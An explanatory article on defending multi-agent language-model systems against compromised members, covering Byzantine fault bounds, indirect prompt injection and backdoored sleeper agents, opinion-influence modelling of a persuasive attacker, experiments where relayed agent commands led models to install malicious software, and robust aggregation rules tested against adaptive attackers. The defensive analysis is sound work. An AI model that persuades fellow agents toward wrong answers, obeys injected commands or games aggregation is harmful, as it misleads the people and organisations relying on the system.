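# Defending multi-agent AI systems against compromised member agents

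## Compromised agents and the aims of a defence

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages to answer a question or complete a task. An agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that reads messages, decides what to do and acts. It often has tools, such as a web browser, and a memory that outlasts a single conversation. Agents in a group can specialise and check one another, but they also act on text that other agents wrote, so an attacker who controls one member can mislead the rest.

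A multi-agent system might buy equipment for a hospital laboratory. When a member of staff asks for a new freezer, a planner agent breaks the request into steps. Two researcher agents search the web, and each recommends a freezer, a seller and a price. A reviewer agent checks their reports against the request, and a fifth agent, which has access to the laboratory's account, makes the payment. All five might run on the same language model and would still count as five agents. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey) by Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) covers 197 works on the security of such systems. It defines a multi-agent system by interaction, as one with at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another.

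The communication graph shows which agents receive messages from which others. In a star, every message passes through the planner, so a researcher can reach the payment agent only through the planner. In a chain, each agent hands its output to the next: planner, first researcher, second researcher, reviewer, payment agent. The payment agent then sees only what the reviewer passes on. In a complete graph, every agent writes to every other agent, so five agents have ten links instead of the four in a star or chain. The payment agent can then compare all the reports itself, but either researcher can also write to it directly.

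### How a member becomes compromised

A compromised agent is a member that an attacker controls or steers. Attackers have often got in through the text an agent reads. Chu (2026) explains in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that they need no account or password, only a way to place words where the agent will look, such as a web page, an email, a document or a database record. For example, a research agent might open a seller's page that contains instructions and follow them as if they came from its owner. This is usually called indirect prompt injection. Chu traces nearly all such attacks to one design flaw, which is that whatever a tool returns enters the agent's working text without any label for how far to trust it.

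A supplier can deliver an agent that is already compromised. The model may carry a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that a rare input triggers and that ordinary functional tests will not reveal. The fault may also lie in a tool. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Chu describes the Postmark incident, in which a compromised MCP server blind-copied agents' outgoing emails to an attacker for an extended period before anyone noticed.

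The third route is open admission, as when the laboratory's planner brings in its second researcher from another company once the job comes up. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, point out that ordinary security planning starts from a fixed list of components, which a team formed on the spot doesn't have. They add that scanning a newcomer's model for hidden code produces many false alarms and many misses. Theirs is a position paper, so its scenarios are plausible but not measured.

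Some attackers take over shared components, such as the router that carries messages or the program that counts votes, rather than a member agent. Most defences against compromised members assume that these components have not been compromised.

### Faulty, compromised and sleeper agents

A benign agent follows the protocol and is free of any attacker's influence, but it can still be faulty, because language models invent facts, misread tables and quote outdated prices. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) assume that honest agents may give poor answers, but only within a known probability distribution, while malicious agents may do anything, including collude. This assumption makes a proof easier, but an attacker who wants the laboratory to overpay by €300 can stay within the range of honest error.

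A sleeper agent is a compromised agent that behaves well until a trigger or a chosen moment. If its model is backdoored, the trigger may come after thousands of sessions, or never during testing. Chu cites experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety training failed to remove such triggers. An agent can also become a sleeper through its memory, by storing hostile text in one session and acting on it weeks later. The first event looks like a normal write and the second like a normal read, so no single session holds evidence of both.

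The other members see only an agent's messages, not what caused them. A research agent that recommends a fraudulent seller may have misjudged an honest-looking page, obeyed an instruction on that page, or carried a backdoor since it joined the system. The reviewing agent can receive the same message in all three cases. It could open the page to check, but it would then read the same text that may have hijacked the research agent. Tracing the cause is even harder between organisations because, as Ko and colleagues note, each keeps its own logs. A model's output also carries no tag to show where the text it processed came from.

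### The Byzantine fault model

Computer scientists studied a version of this problem long before language models, and they designed defences that work regardless of why a member misbehaves. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. A Byzantine member may deviate from the protocol in any way, through malice or malfunction, and may tell different members different things. A defence that tolerates Byzantine members can therefore handle both faulty and compromised ones, up to some number.

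The paper sets two requirements for a member that sends an order to the others. All loyal recipients must follow the same order, and if the sender is loyal, it must be the order that the sender gave. With unsigned messages, a group of n members can meet both requirements in the presence of f Byzantine ones only if

n ≥ 3f + 1.

Three agents are too few to tolerate one traitor. In the laboratory, the planner should send the same instruction, "pay" or "hold", to the reviewer and the payment agent, which then tell each other what they received. Suppose the payment agent received "pay" and the reviewer reports "hold". The payment agent cannot tell whether the reviewer is lying or the planner sent two different instructions, because it sees the same two messages in both cases. It must obey the planner if the reviewer is lying, so it must also obey the planner in the other case. By the same reasoning,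 a benign reviewer that received "hold" must hold. If the planner is the liar, the two benign agents therefore act differently.

Adding a fourth agent solves this problem. Each of the three recipients now passes on the instruction it received and takes the majority of the three values it holds. If one recipient lies, each of the other two still has two true values and one false one. If the planner lies, it can send three conflicting values, but all three recipients then hold the same set and reach the same result. Larger groups repeat the relay over more rounds. The laboratory's five agents can therefore tolerate one Byzantine member, if each agent can write to every other. Tolerating two would require seven agents.

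In the Byzantine generals problem, digital signatures remove the requirement that fewer than a third of the agents be compromised, because two contradictory instructions signed by the same planner prove that it is faulty. Signatures verify who sent a message but not whether it is true, so a hijacked research agent can still sign bad advice with its own valid key.

Once all members hold the same set of answers, the group still has to combine them. Many methods for doing so rely on an easier condition, an honest majority, which means that fewer than half of the members are compromised or wrong together. Yang and colleagues give the case of three malicious agents among seven, which breaks the classical bound but still leaves a simple majority of four honest agents. The exact limit varies between papers. Jo and Park require f < ⌊(N − 1)/2⌋, where f is the number of bad workers among N, so they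 allow two bad workers out of seven, while a bare majority would allow three.

This theory is an awkward fit for language-model agents. Lamport and colleagues wrote that majority voting makes a computer reliable on the assumption that all the working processors produce the same output from the same input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two benign researchers with identical instructions may recommend different freezers. Even when they agree, they will word their answers differently, and a program that looks for identical answers will find no majority. Something, often another language model, has to judge whether two paragraphs amount to the same vote. The theorem also treats f as a fixed upper limit, but hijacks can spread from agent to agent, and one bad supplier can compromise several members at once. In a system that admits or creates agents as it runs,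 n changes as well.

Chu's conclusion that the classical guarantees do not apply to networks of language-model agents seems too strong. Ordinary code can do the relaying and counting, and the theorem then holds for whatever values the models supply, as long as f stays within its limit. The theorem guarantees that benign agents end up with the same value, but not that the value is a good one.

Agreement is less reliable when designers leave the models to reach it by talking. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) ran 600 simulations in which groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents had up to 50 rounds to settle on a number between 0 and 50. Any agent's starting number was a valid answer, no agent had a stake in the result, and none was compromised. Only 41.6% of the runs ended in valid agreement. The share was 67.4% for Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters and 15.8% for the version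 with 8 billion, and it fell as groups grew. Both models are small, and stronger ones may well do better at such a simple game.

### Exposure

The classical bound counts every Byzantine member equally, but the laboratory's agents differ greatly in exposure. An agent's exposure is how much harm it could do if an attacker compromised it, given its weight in decisions, the agents it reaches, and the data and tools it can use. The payment agent can empty an account, while a researcher can only make recommendations, which must pass a second researcher and a reviewer before any money is spent.

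An agent's exposure is separate from its chance of compromise, and agents with higher exposure are often less likely to be compromised. The researchers read the open web all day, while the payment agent reads a few short internal messages. To illustrate with invented figures, if an attacker hijacks a researcher in one purchase out of 50, and the reviewer catches enough of the damage to keep the average loss per hijack to €100, the expected loss is €2 per purchase. If an attacker hijacks the payment agent in one purchase out of 2,000 and takes €50,000, the expected loss is €25 per purchase.

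The communication graph changes these sums. According to Yang and colleagues, it matters both which members an attacker can reach and what authority it can reach through them. In a complete graph, a payment agent that acts on any colleague's message in effect gives both researchers its bank access. Human sign-off may help less than hoped. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a threat list drafted with the help of generative AI, describes an approval screen that shows one agent's stated intent but hides that a second agent will call the payment service.

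### What a defence can do, and what it costs

A defence can limit a compromised member in four ways. It can give the member less weight, for instance by taking the median of several researchers' price estimates, since one absurd figure barely changes the median but can greatly change the average. It can ignore the member's messages, as when the reviewer discards a report that contains instructions instead of only product data. It can avoid selecting the member, so that the planner sends the job to a different researcher. Or it can restrict the member's authority, for example by allowing the payment agent to pay only sellers on an approved list, and never more than €10,000. A spending limit works even if nobody identifies the compromised agent, whereas ignoring or not selecting a particular agent requires at least a suspicion about it.

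Wrongly suspecting benign agents is one of the two harms that every defence has to account for. If ten of 1,000 messages come from a compromised agent, a filter that catches all ten but misjudges only 5% of the rest also discards about 50 good messages. In a team with two researchers, wrongly excluding one leaves nobody to contradict the other. Even a warning can do harm. When Berdoz and colleagues told agents running on the larger model that Byzantine members might be present, valid agreement fell from 75.4% to 59.1%, although every member was honest.

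The other drawback is the extra computation. Each second opinion requires another model call, which costs money and takes time. In the classical protocol, the number of messages needed to pass on one value grows with the product (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1), which is already 120 for seven members and two traitors. Lamport and colleagues thought that reliability against arbitrary faults was probably "inherently expensive", and that the only way to reduce the expense was to assume something about how members fail.

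Researchers usually measure the benefit by the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker gets the outcome it wanted. Chu cites rates of 50–80% for hijacks of commercial coding agents. When honest error can produce the same outcome, the rate needs to be compared with a baseline from trials without an attacker. If the laboratory's researchers choose an overpriced seller in 10% of trials at baseline and 15% under attack, the attacker accounts for only about five percentage points.

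How well a defence performs also depends on the attacker. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts its behaviour to it. Many experiments use simpler attackers. Jo and Park, for example, simulated bad workers by inserting advertisements into normal answers and changing numbers at random, regardless of the defence. An adaptive attacker could always use the same fixed behaviour, so the attack success rate measured this way is a lower bound on what a capable adaptive attacker could achieve.

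## How one agent changes what a group concludes

A compromised researcher in the laboratory has to persuade the agents that control its access to the bank account, and those agents may discuss the purchase for several rounds before anyone pays. In March 2026, a research team used a model from the social sciences to work out how much one agent can influence such a discussion.

### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

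Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published the model in 1990 to describe how people in a group influence one another's opinions. Each agent i has a belief b_i(t) after round t. Here it is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the agent thinks it is that the fraudulent seller is the right choice. The agent also has a prior belief s_i, which it formed before it read any messages. In each round it mixes its prior belief, its current belief and its neighbours' beliefs:

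b_i(t+1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i) [α_i b_i(t) + (1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)].

Gamma (γ) is the agent's stubbornness, the share of every new belief that comes from its prior. Alpha (α) is its retention, which sets how the remainder is split between its current belief and its neighbours' beliefs. The influence weights w_ij add up to 1 across agent i's neighbours, and each is the share of the neighbours' part that comes from agent j. High retention without stubbornness slows an agent's changes of belief but doesn't limit how far it can eventually move, whereas stubbornness pulls it back towards its prior in every round.

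Suppose the planner, the two researchers and the reviewer discuss the freezer, and each reads everyone else's messages. One researcher is compromised and stays at 1 throughout. The other three start at 0 and pay equal attention to their three colleagues, so each gives the attacker a weight of w = 1/3. With γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, every benign agent moves to 0.8 × 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.13 in the first round. From the second round on, the benign agents are also influenced by one another's doubts, and they reach 0.22 in the second round and 0.28 in the third.

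The movement stops when the pull of the attacker balances the pull of the prior. The three benign agents are identical, so they share one belief b, and setting b(t+1) equal to b(t) gives

b = k / (γ + k), where k = (1 − γ)(1 − α)w.

The quantity k is the share of each new belief that comes directly from the attacker. In the example, k is 0.133, and the benign agents' beliefs settle at 0.40. If they give the attacker only a tenth of their attention, their beliefs settle at 0.17.

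Without any stubbornness, the formula becomes k/k, which is 1 for any positive w. The attacker then fully persuades the other agents, even if they give it very little weight, because nothing pulls them back. This may take a long time, so limiting the length of a discussion gives some protection. With γ = 0, α = 0.5 and w = 0.1, for example, the benign agents are still at 0.40 after ten rounds.

At a resting belief of 0.40, all three benign agents would still choose the honest seller, but they started out certain. If each had started with a doubt of 0.2, they would have settled at 0.52 and chosen the fraudulent seller. The outcome also depends on how the group turns beliefs into a decision. In the original example, the honest seller wins three to one if the payment agent counts votes, but if the agent averages the four beliefs, including the attacker's, it gets 0.55 and pays the fraudulent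 seller.

### How well the model fits language-model agents

The March 2026 team tested the equation on agents built on six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The agents discussed each of 200 multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. Half the questions came from a test of common sense, and half asked which software tool suited a request. The team instructed the attacker to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer as its own opinion. In every round, each agent reported a probability for each option. The team fitted γ, α and w to these probabilities afterwards, and the agents did not use the equation themselves.

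The equation fit the data closely, with R² (the share of the variation it accounts for) ranging from 0.85 to 0.98 across models and question sets. When the team fitted it only to the rounds up to the seventh and used it to predict the last three, R² ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. This second test is probably easier than it sounds, because most discussions settled in fewer than ten rounds and a curve that has already gone flat is easy to extend. A good fit to past discussions also doesn't tell a designer how stubborn a new model will be.

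The equation also doesn't represent the content of an argument. In one discussion, all five benign agents, running on Gemini 3 Flash, correctly picked a text-messaging tool for a request to send a text message. The attacker argued that the tool's obvious name was a decoy and that the right choice was a tool named petFood. By the second round all five had switched to petFood, and by the end they gave it a probability of about 99%. The equation can reproduce a switch like this only if the benign agents' stubbornness is set close to zero, which describes what happened but doesn't explain why such a weak argument worked.

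### Hub and leaf attackers

In a star network, the central agent is the hub and the outer agents are the leaves. Every leaf gives a compromised hub a weight of w = 1. With the values of γ and α used above, benign leaves settle at 0.67 regardless of their number. A compromised leaf can influence the other leaves only by first changing the hub's belief. Because the hub divides its attention among all the leaves, that influence is weaker when it reaches the others.

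For groups of six, the table compares the equation's results with the attack success that the team measured. Attack success is the share of benign agents that the attacker turned from the right answer to a wrong one, on questions that all of them got right without an attacker.

| Attacker's position | Resting belief of benign agents (γ = 0.2, α = 0.5) | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.67 | 65% |
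| Member of a complete graph | 0.29 | 33% |
| Leaf of a star | 0.21 for the hub, 0.14 for the other leaves | 24% |

The numbers in the two columns are similar partly by chance, because the columns measure different things and the values of γ and α are only illustrative. The experiment confirms only the order of the numbers. For the laboratory, a hijacked planner at the centre of a star is much more dangerous than a hijacked researcher at the edge, even if neither can access the account.

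The measured averages overstate the danger to an ordinary group because, in half of the trials, the benign agents were told to be extremely agreeable. When they were told to be moderately agreeable and moderately persuasive, an attacker in a complete graph succeeded 5–25% of the time against five of the six models and 62–70% of the time against Ministral 3, the smallest.

Making agents more agreeable through those instructions sometimes lowered the attacker's success, although in the equation more openness to colleagues always helps the attacker in the end. When moderately persuasive agents on GPT-OSS-120B were made very agreeable, a hub attacker's success on the common-sense questions rose from 15% to 99%, but an attacker's success in a complete graph fell from 10% to 2%. A very agreeable agent probably follows the majority of what it reads, and in a complete graph of six agents it reads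 four benign colleagues and one attacker. With Gemini 3 Flash, however, the same change raised the attacker's success in the complete graph from 25% to 92%.

### Three ways to weaken the attacker

The formula for the resting belief implies that a designer can reduce the attacker's influence by lowering w or by raising γ or α. Adding benign agents or reducing trust in the attacker can lower w.

Adding benign agents dilutes the attacker's share of attention. Going from three benign agents to ten cuts w from 1/3 to 1/10 and the resting belief from 0.40 to 0.17. In a complete graph, it also raises the number of messages agents have to read each round from 12 to 110. The gain depends on agents dividing their attention evenly. An attacker persuasive enough to hold a third of everyone's attention keeps the resting belief at 0.40 in a group of any size. In the team's experiments, growing the group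 from four agents to eight generally lowered attack success, but not enough to offset having the attacker at the hub.

Making agents more stubborn can protect the group without adding members. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.5 in the original example lowers the resting belief from 0.40 to 0.14, and raising α from 0.5 to 0.8 instead lowers it to 0.21. In practice, a designer would do this by writing stricter instructions or making agents check claims against a trusted database. Instructions alone had little effect on Ministral 3, which didn't follow them consistently.

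A stubborn agent also holds on to its own mistakes. Suppose there is no attacker, but the reviewer misreads a page and starts at 1 while the other three agents stay at 0. With γ = 0.2, the reviewer drops to 0.33 and accepts the correction. With γ = 0.5, it stays at 0.67 and keeps recommending the fraudulent seller. The purpose of using a group is to let agents benefit from discussion, and stubborn agents benefit much less.

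Distrusting the attacker achieves as much as adding seven benign agents. If the three benign agents cut its weight from 1/3 to 1/10, they settle at 0.17 with no extra model calls. But somebody has to know which agent to distrust, and distrusting the wrong one is worse than doing nothing. If the group wrongly ignores the honest researcher, the attacker's weight with the other two benign agents rises to 1/2, and they settle at 0.50 instead of 0.40. In the March 2026 study, trust weights came from questions with known answers, so the defence gave more influence to an attacker that answered those questions correctly.

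### Stalled agreement and betrayed cooperation

A compromised agent can do damage without convincing anyone, and disrupting a group's work is easier than steering it to a wrong answer. In the number game of Berdoz and colleagues, valid agreement was already rare among honest agents, and a few Byzantine agents made it rarer. Most of the failed runs timed out or stopped converging, and few ended with the group agreeing on a corrupted number. In the laboratory, the group would similarly end up with no freezer rather than the wrong one.

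*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) tested whether benign agents stop listening to another agent once they have caught it lying. It used a Stag Hunt, a standard game about trust. Four agents, each on a different language model, played five rounds. In each round, every agent first broadcast one word and then chose to hunt a stag or a hare. An agent that chose the stag earned 10 points if all four did so and nothing otherwise, while an agent that chose the hare always earned 3. In 20 of the games, one agent was replaced by a script that always broadcast "stag" and then chose the hare.

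The rules made it impossible for a group with a betrayer to catch the stag, so the behaviour of the other three agents is more informative. They chose the stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second, after one betrayal, and 38% in the last. In games without a betrayer, the rate fell only from 98% to 85%. The agents' written reasoning shows that they had identified the betrayal by the second round.

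The other three players could not have recovered the 10 points by changing their behaviour, so El Mir and colleagues are a little unfair to describe this as a failure to adapt collectively. Each player could do no better than hunt the hare for 3 points. Mixtral and DeepSeek did so for the rest of the game in every trial and averaged 2.42 points a round. Qwen and Llama did so in only 5 of 28 trials and averaged 0.45. In the fifth round of one trial, Qwen noted that another player had consistently hunted the hare, but chose the stag again because everyone's words still sounded cooperative. Of the four models, only Qwen and Llama mostly carried on as before after noticing the betrayal. In the terms of the Friedkin-Johnsen model, they recognised the liar but did not reduce the weight they gave it.

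These models date from 2024, and a model's reaction can depend on the group it is in. GPT-4o, which the experimenters added in later runs, switched permanently to the hare in every trial with some groups of four, but in fewer than half of the trials with groups of five and six.

When the experimenters also put the betrayer in a star, the benign agents chose the stag 13% of the time if the betrayer was the hub and 28% if it was a leaf. This seems to support the ordering in the opinion experiments, but agents chose the stag only 24% of the time in a star with no betrayer. The prompt for the star with no betrayer told most agents that they could not see some messages, and asked "Is it safe to cooperate?" When the experimenters hid the same messages without mentioning it, and also left out the number of players, agents chose the stag 88% of the time. Much of the lost cooperation may therefore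 come from the wording of the prompt rather than from the star or the betrayer.

### Commands from other agents

An agent needs several rounds to win an argument with other agents, but it may need only one message to get them to follow a command. In 2025 another team tested how 18 language models responded to a request to install malicious software on the computer they were working on. In one version, the team asked an agent directly. In another, it hid the request in a document that the agent would look up. In the third, one agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent, which ran on the same model and could operate the computer.

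Seventeen of the 18 models installed the software when the user asked directly, 15 did when the request came from the document, and all 18 did when another agent passed it on. Llama 4 had resisted both the user and the document, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 had resisted only the document. The user who had asked an ordinary question about the document received a correct answer and saw no sign that anything was wrong.

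The 100% figure is the share of models that the attack succeeded against at least once, not the share of attempts that succeeded. The team tried six wordings up to three times each, and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt worked. They also deliberately gave the models very short instructions, with only a general request to work securely, to see what protection the models had by themselves. Newer models, or models given more careful instructions, may do better.

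The team concludes that models apply looser rules to other agents than to people, but the experiment's design allows a simpler explanation. The second agent's only job was to carry out what the first one sent, and it received the command without the surrounding text that had made other models suspicious. The laboratory's payment agent is in the same position, because it never sees the web page that hijacked the researcher.

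## Combining answers so that a few bad ones count little

In a discussion, a compromised researcher can sway the other agents before they decide. A designer can prevent this by having several agents answer the same question separately and having ordinary code combine their answers. Robust aggregation means combining them with a rule that lets a limited number of bad answers move the result only a little. It works only where several agents do the same job. The laboratory could have five researchers price the same freezer, but it has only one payment agent, so no other agent can outvote it.

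### Majority vote

The simplest rule is to choose the option with the most votes. If the benign agents are a majority and all vote the same way, their option wins.

However, benign agents often split their votes, which can let a small minority win. Suppose nine benign researchers and three compromised ones vote on which freezer to choose from a catalogue. Five of the freezers are good, and the benign researchers split their votes among them 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1. The compromised researchers all vote for a sixth freezer, which wins with three of the twelve votes.

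*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure in its own voting protocol. Ten agents, two of them compromised, judged whether some evidence supported a claim about the climate. Of the eight benign agents, five voted "insufficient" and three voted "support". The two compromised agents also voted "support", which tied the vote at five each, and the protocol's published tie-break favoured "support".

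If at most f agents are compromised, a safe rule accepts a winner only if it leads the runner-up by more than f votes. At most f of the winner's votes can be false, so it would still be ahead if only the benign votes counted. With two compromised agents, the lead has to be at least three. In a test on 50 claims, this stricter rule reduced the share on which the group reached a verdict from 90% to 72%, and from 92% to 64% when the compromised agents could read the other answers before voting. Requiring a lead of only one vote prevented the one bad verdict in the test with almost no loss of verdicts, but it does not guarantee a safe result against two attackers.

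### Median and trimmed mean

Numbers allow more than voting because they have an order. Suppose five researchers estimate the price of a freezer in thousands of euros. Four benign ones report 10, 11, 12 and 13, and a compromised one reports 1000. The mean is 209.2. The median sorts the estimates and takes the middle one, which for an odd number n is

median = x₍₍ₙ₊₁₎/₂₎.

Here it is 12. The trimmed mean drops the k lowest and k highest estimates and averages the rest:

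trimmed mean = (x₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + x₍ₙ₋ₖ₎) / (n − 2k).

With k = 1, it drops 10 and 1000, and the result is again 12. One of the dropped estimates is benign, because the designer can't know in advance which end the attacker will choose and so has to trim both.

Statisticians compare rules for combining values by their breakdown point, the smallest share of bad values that can push the result as far as an attacker likes. A single bad value can do this to the mean. The median stays within the range of the benign estimates as long as fewer than half the values are bad. The trimmed mean, which drops the k highest and k lowest values before averaging, stays within that range as long as no more than k values are bad.

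### Geometric median and Krum

Most rules of this kind come from distributed machine learning, where many computers train one model together. Each computer sends a gradient, a long list of numbers that describes how to adjust the model, and a server averages the lists. One faulty computer can ruin an average, so researchers looked for rules that could combine whole lists without this weakness.

Taking the median of each number separately can produce a combination far from anything that was sent. If three computers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the separate medians give (0, 0, 0). The geometric median treats each list as a point in space and finds the point z with the smallest total distance to all of them:

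z = argmin Σᵢ ‖z − xᵢ‖.

The geometric median minimises the sum of distances to the points, so each point pulls it with the same strength, however far away the point is. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so a distant point pulls harder. The geometric median has a breakdown point of one half, and for single numbers it is the ordinary median.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, selects one of the submitted points instead of computing a new one. Each point i gets the score

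s(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 other points j closest to i,

and the lowest score wins. The designer has to choose f beforehand, and the method's guarantee requires n ≥ 2f + 3, so five members tolerate one attacker. In the freezer example, each estimate is compared with its two nearest neighbours. The estimates 11 and 12 both score 1 + 1 = 2, while 10 and 13 score 1 + 4 = 5. The estimate of 1000 scores almost two million.

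### An attacker that looks ordinary

If the compromised researcher reports 13 instead of 1000, no rule can tell it from the benign researcher that reported the same number.

| Rule | Bad members tolerated | Result if the attacker reports 1000 | Result if it reports 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | None | 209.2 | 11.8 |
| Median or geometric median | Fewer than half | 12 | 12 |
| Trimmed mean | Up to k | 12 | 12 |
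| Krum | Up to (n − 3)/2 | 11 or 12 | 13 |

Krum does worse against the modest lie than against the absurd one. The two estimates of 13 are at distance 0 from each other and 1 from 12, so each scores 1, which beats every other estimate. The attacker has moved the result to the top of the benign range by matching the highest benign estimate, but it can't move the result any further. These rules limit the damage an attacker can do but don't identify the attacker.

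Researchers in distributed machine learning ran into this problem early. Xu and colleagues describe two papers, *A Little Is Enough* and *Fall of Empires*, in which colluding computers defeated such defences with gradients that looked ordinary. In *A Little Is Enough*, the false gradients stayed within the natural variation of the honest computers' gradients. Small errors add up in training because the server combines gradients thousands of times. The laboratory would likewise lose little on one freezer but could lose a lot over years of purchases. An attacker can also deviate further without standing out when the benign members disagree more, and they often disagree widely when they write free text.

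### Three routes for free text

A program can't sort or average written recommendations. It can ask every agent to end with a choice from a fixed list and count the votes, but this discards their reasons. It can also compare the texts as embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a long list of numbers that a trained model produces from a text, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for the opposite one. The designer can also have other agents score the answers, which gives the program numbers to combine.

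### Scoring answers with DecentLLMs

Jo and Park used scoring in a system called DecentLLMs, which divides its agents into workers and evaluators. A user sends a question to all the workers, and each answers without seeing the others' work. A broadcast protocol prevents workers from sending different answers to different evaluators. Each evaluator then marks every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five kinds of fault: contradicting known facts, inventing facts, departing from the instructions, departing from the context, and faulty logic. Higher marks mean fewer faults.

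The evaluators exchange their marks, and each one computes the geometric median of the five-number lists that an answer received. The result is also a list of five numbers. The paper doesn't explain how these become a single score, but its example scores out of 100 suggest that the program adds them up. The answer with the highest score wins. Because all evaluators hold the same marks, they reach the same winner without a leader.

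On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, DecentLLMs answered 71 correctly. Jo and Park compare this with 64 and 50 for two kinds of protocol in which a leader proposes an answer and the others approve it. They estimated those two scores by assuming that the leader's answer would rank about a third or halfway down the list, without running the protocols. The evaluators included models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, while the largest worker model had 27 billion parameters, so asking one evaluator to answer the questions might have worked just as well.

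The stronger result is that DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach agreement regardless of how many evaluators were bad. In the simulated worst case, where one bad leader follows another, the other protocols took longer with each additional bad leader.

Jo and Park also tested how many dishonest evaluators the rule could withstand, using one question, ten answers and eight honest evaluators. They added evaluators that gave full marks to a compromised worker's answer and zero to all the others. A correct answer stayed in first place with six dishonest evaluators but lost with seven, although the eight honest ones were still a majority. A breakdown point of one half guarantees only that a dishonest minority can't move the result arbitrarily far, and on a scale from 0 to 100 a much smaller shift can change a ranking. The seven false lists of marks were identical, so their effects added up,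 while the eight honest lists differed and partly cancelled one another out.

The published marks show how other rules would have done. The eight honest evaluators gave the winning answer 710 points in total and the compromised worker's answer 181. Under a plain average, the correct answer would still have won against five dishonest evaluators, only one fewer than under the geometric median. Under an ordinary median of the total marks, the best correct answers would have beaten the compromised one by 66 to 39 even with all seven dishonest evaluators. One question can't settle which rule is best, but it suggests that robust rules gain less over averaging when evaluators can't report extreme values such as 1000.

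### When honest evaluators are fooled

The geometric median protects DecentLLMs against evaluators that lie. It doesn't help against an answer that deceives honest evaluators, because the median of several inflated scores is also inflated. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) tested this weakness in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*. They kept the scoring and the geometric median but had a single manager agent run all the evaluators and pick the winner, so their results apply to the scoring rule and not to the leaderless protocol around it.

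In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the manager split tasks from education, finance, healthcare, law and news among four groups of ten agents. Two of the ten agents in one group were compromised and could work together. The attacker wanted either any wrong solution or one particular wrong solution chosen beforehand. It improved its answers over 15 rounds by testing them on its own copy of the system. The researchers varied whether the attacker knew the benign agents' answers, the rule for combining answers, and the manager's language model, giving eight combinations.

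An attacker that knew the rule for combining answers, the model and the benign answers made DecentLLMs produce a wrong solution in 90–94% of tasks, depending on the field, and the attacker's chosen solution in 80–85%. An attacker that knew none of the three still caused a wrong solution in 47–54%. Knowing the rule helped most. An attacker that knew the model and saw the benign answers, but had to guess the rule, succeeded 47–57% of the time, while one that knew the rule and the model, but couldn't see the other answers, succeeded 83–92% of the time.

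Three simpler attacks, which didn't revise their answers after feedback, produced a wrong solution in at most 15% of tasks. Testing DecentLLMs against only those attacks would have made it seem fairly safe.

### Selecting the most typical answer

Wang and colleagues propose a different rule, SecMAS, which selects the most typical answer without judging quality. It turns each of the m answers in a group into an embedding. For every answer, it adds up the cosine similarities to the m − f − 2 most similar other answers, where f is the largest number of compromised agents the designer expects. It then selects the answer with the highest total.

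Choosing the answer with the highest total similarity to the others is Krum applied to embeddings. For vectors u and v of length 1, the squared distance ‖u − v‖² equals 2 − 2cos(u, v), so this answer also has the lowest total squared distance. Selecting an existing answer suits text better than taking the geometric median, because a point between several embeddings usually isn't the embedding of any answer an agent wrote.

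The rule comes with a guarantee. If every benign answer has a cosine similarity above 1 − ε to the correct answer, the selected answer has a similarity above 1 − C²ε, where

C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2)/(m − 2f − 1)).

The benign answers all lie near the correct one, so they lie near one another and get good scores. A malicious answer can win only if its score is at least as good. At most f − 1 of its neighbours are malicious, so at least m − 2f − 1 are benign. It has to be close to one of those benign answers, which keeps it fairly close to the correct answer. Wang and colleagues assume that benign answers rarely stray far from the correct one, with a spread of σ. Under that assumption, the guarantee holds with probability greater than 1 − m·exp(−ε²/2σ²).

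With ten agents and f = 2, C² is about 10.2, which makes the guarantee weak. The guaranteed similarity reaches even 0.5 only if every benign answer has a similarity of at least 0.95 to the correct one. In the experiments, final solutions had a similarity of only about 0.8 to the correct solution without an attack. If the individual answers were no closer than that, the guaranteed minimum would be about −1.04, which any text meets because cosine similarity is never below −1.

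A second theorem limits how similar the selected answer can be to the one the attacker chose. The limit is the similarity between the correct answer and the attacker's, plus an allowance for the spread of the benign answers. But a fraudulent recommendation might differ from an honest one only in the seller's name, and the two would then be so similar that the limit would exclude almost nothing.

SecMAS performed much better in the experiments than these theorems can explain. When the attacker had full knowledge, including a description of SecMAS, SecMAS gave a wrong solution in at most 2 of 100 tasks in any field and never gave the one the attacker had chosen. Without an attack, its solutions were about as close to the correct ones as those of the other rules.

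However, the test favoured a rule based on similarity. The attacker's chosen solutions had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the system's normal ones, so they were easy to tell apart. Even when any wrong solution counted as a success, the program that graded the attacker's drafts gave higher scores to those further from the correct solution, which steered the attacker away from subtle errors. The designers also set f to 2, the true number of compromised agents, and the system solved every task when there was no attack. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the tasks and their correct solutions, drove the attack and judged its success, although Claude Opus 5 checked the solutions to the tasks.

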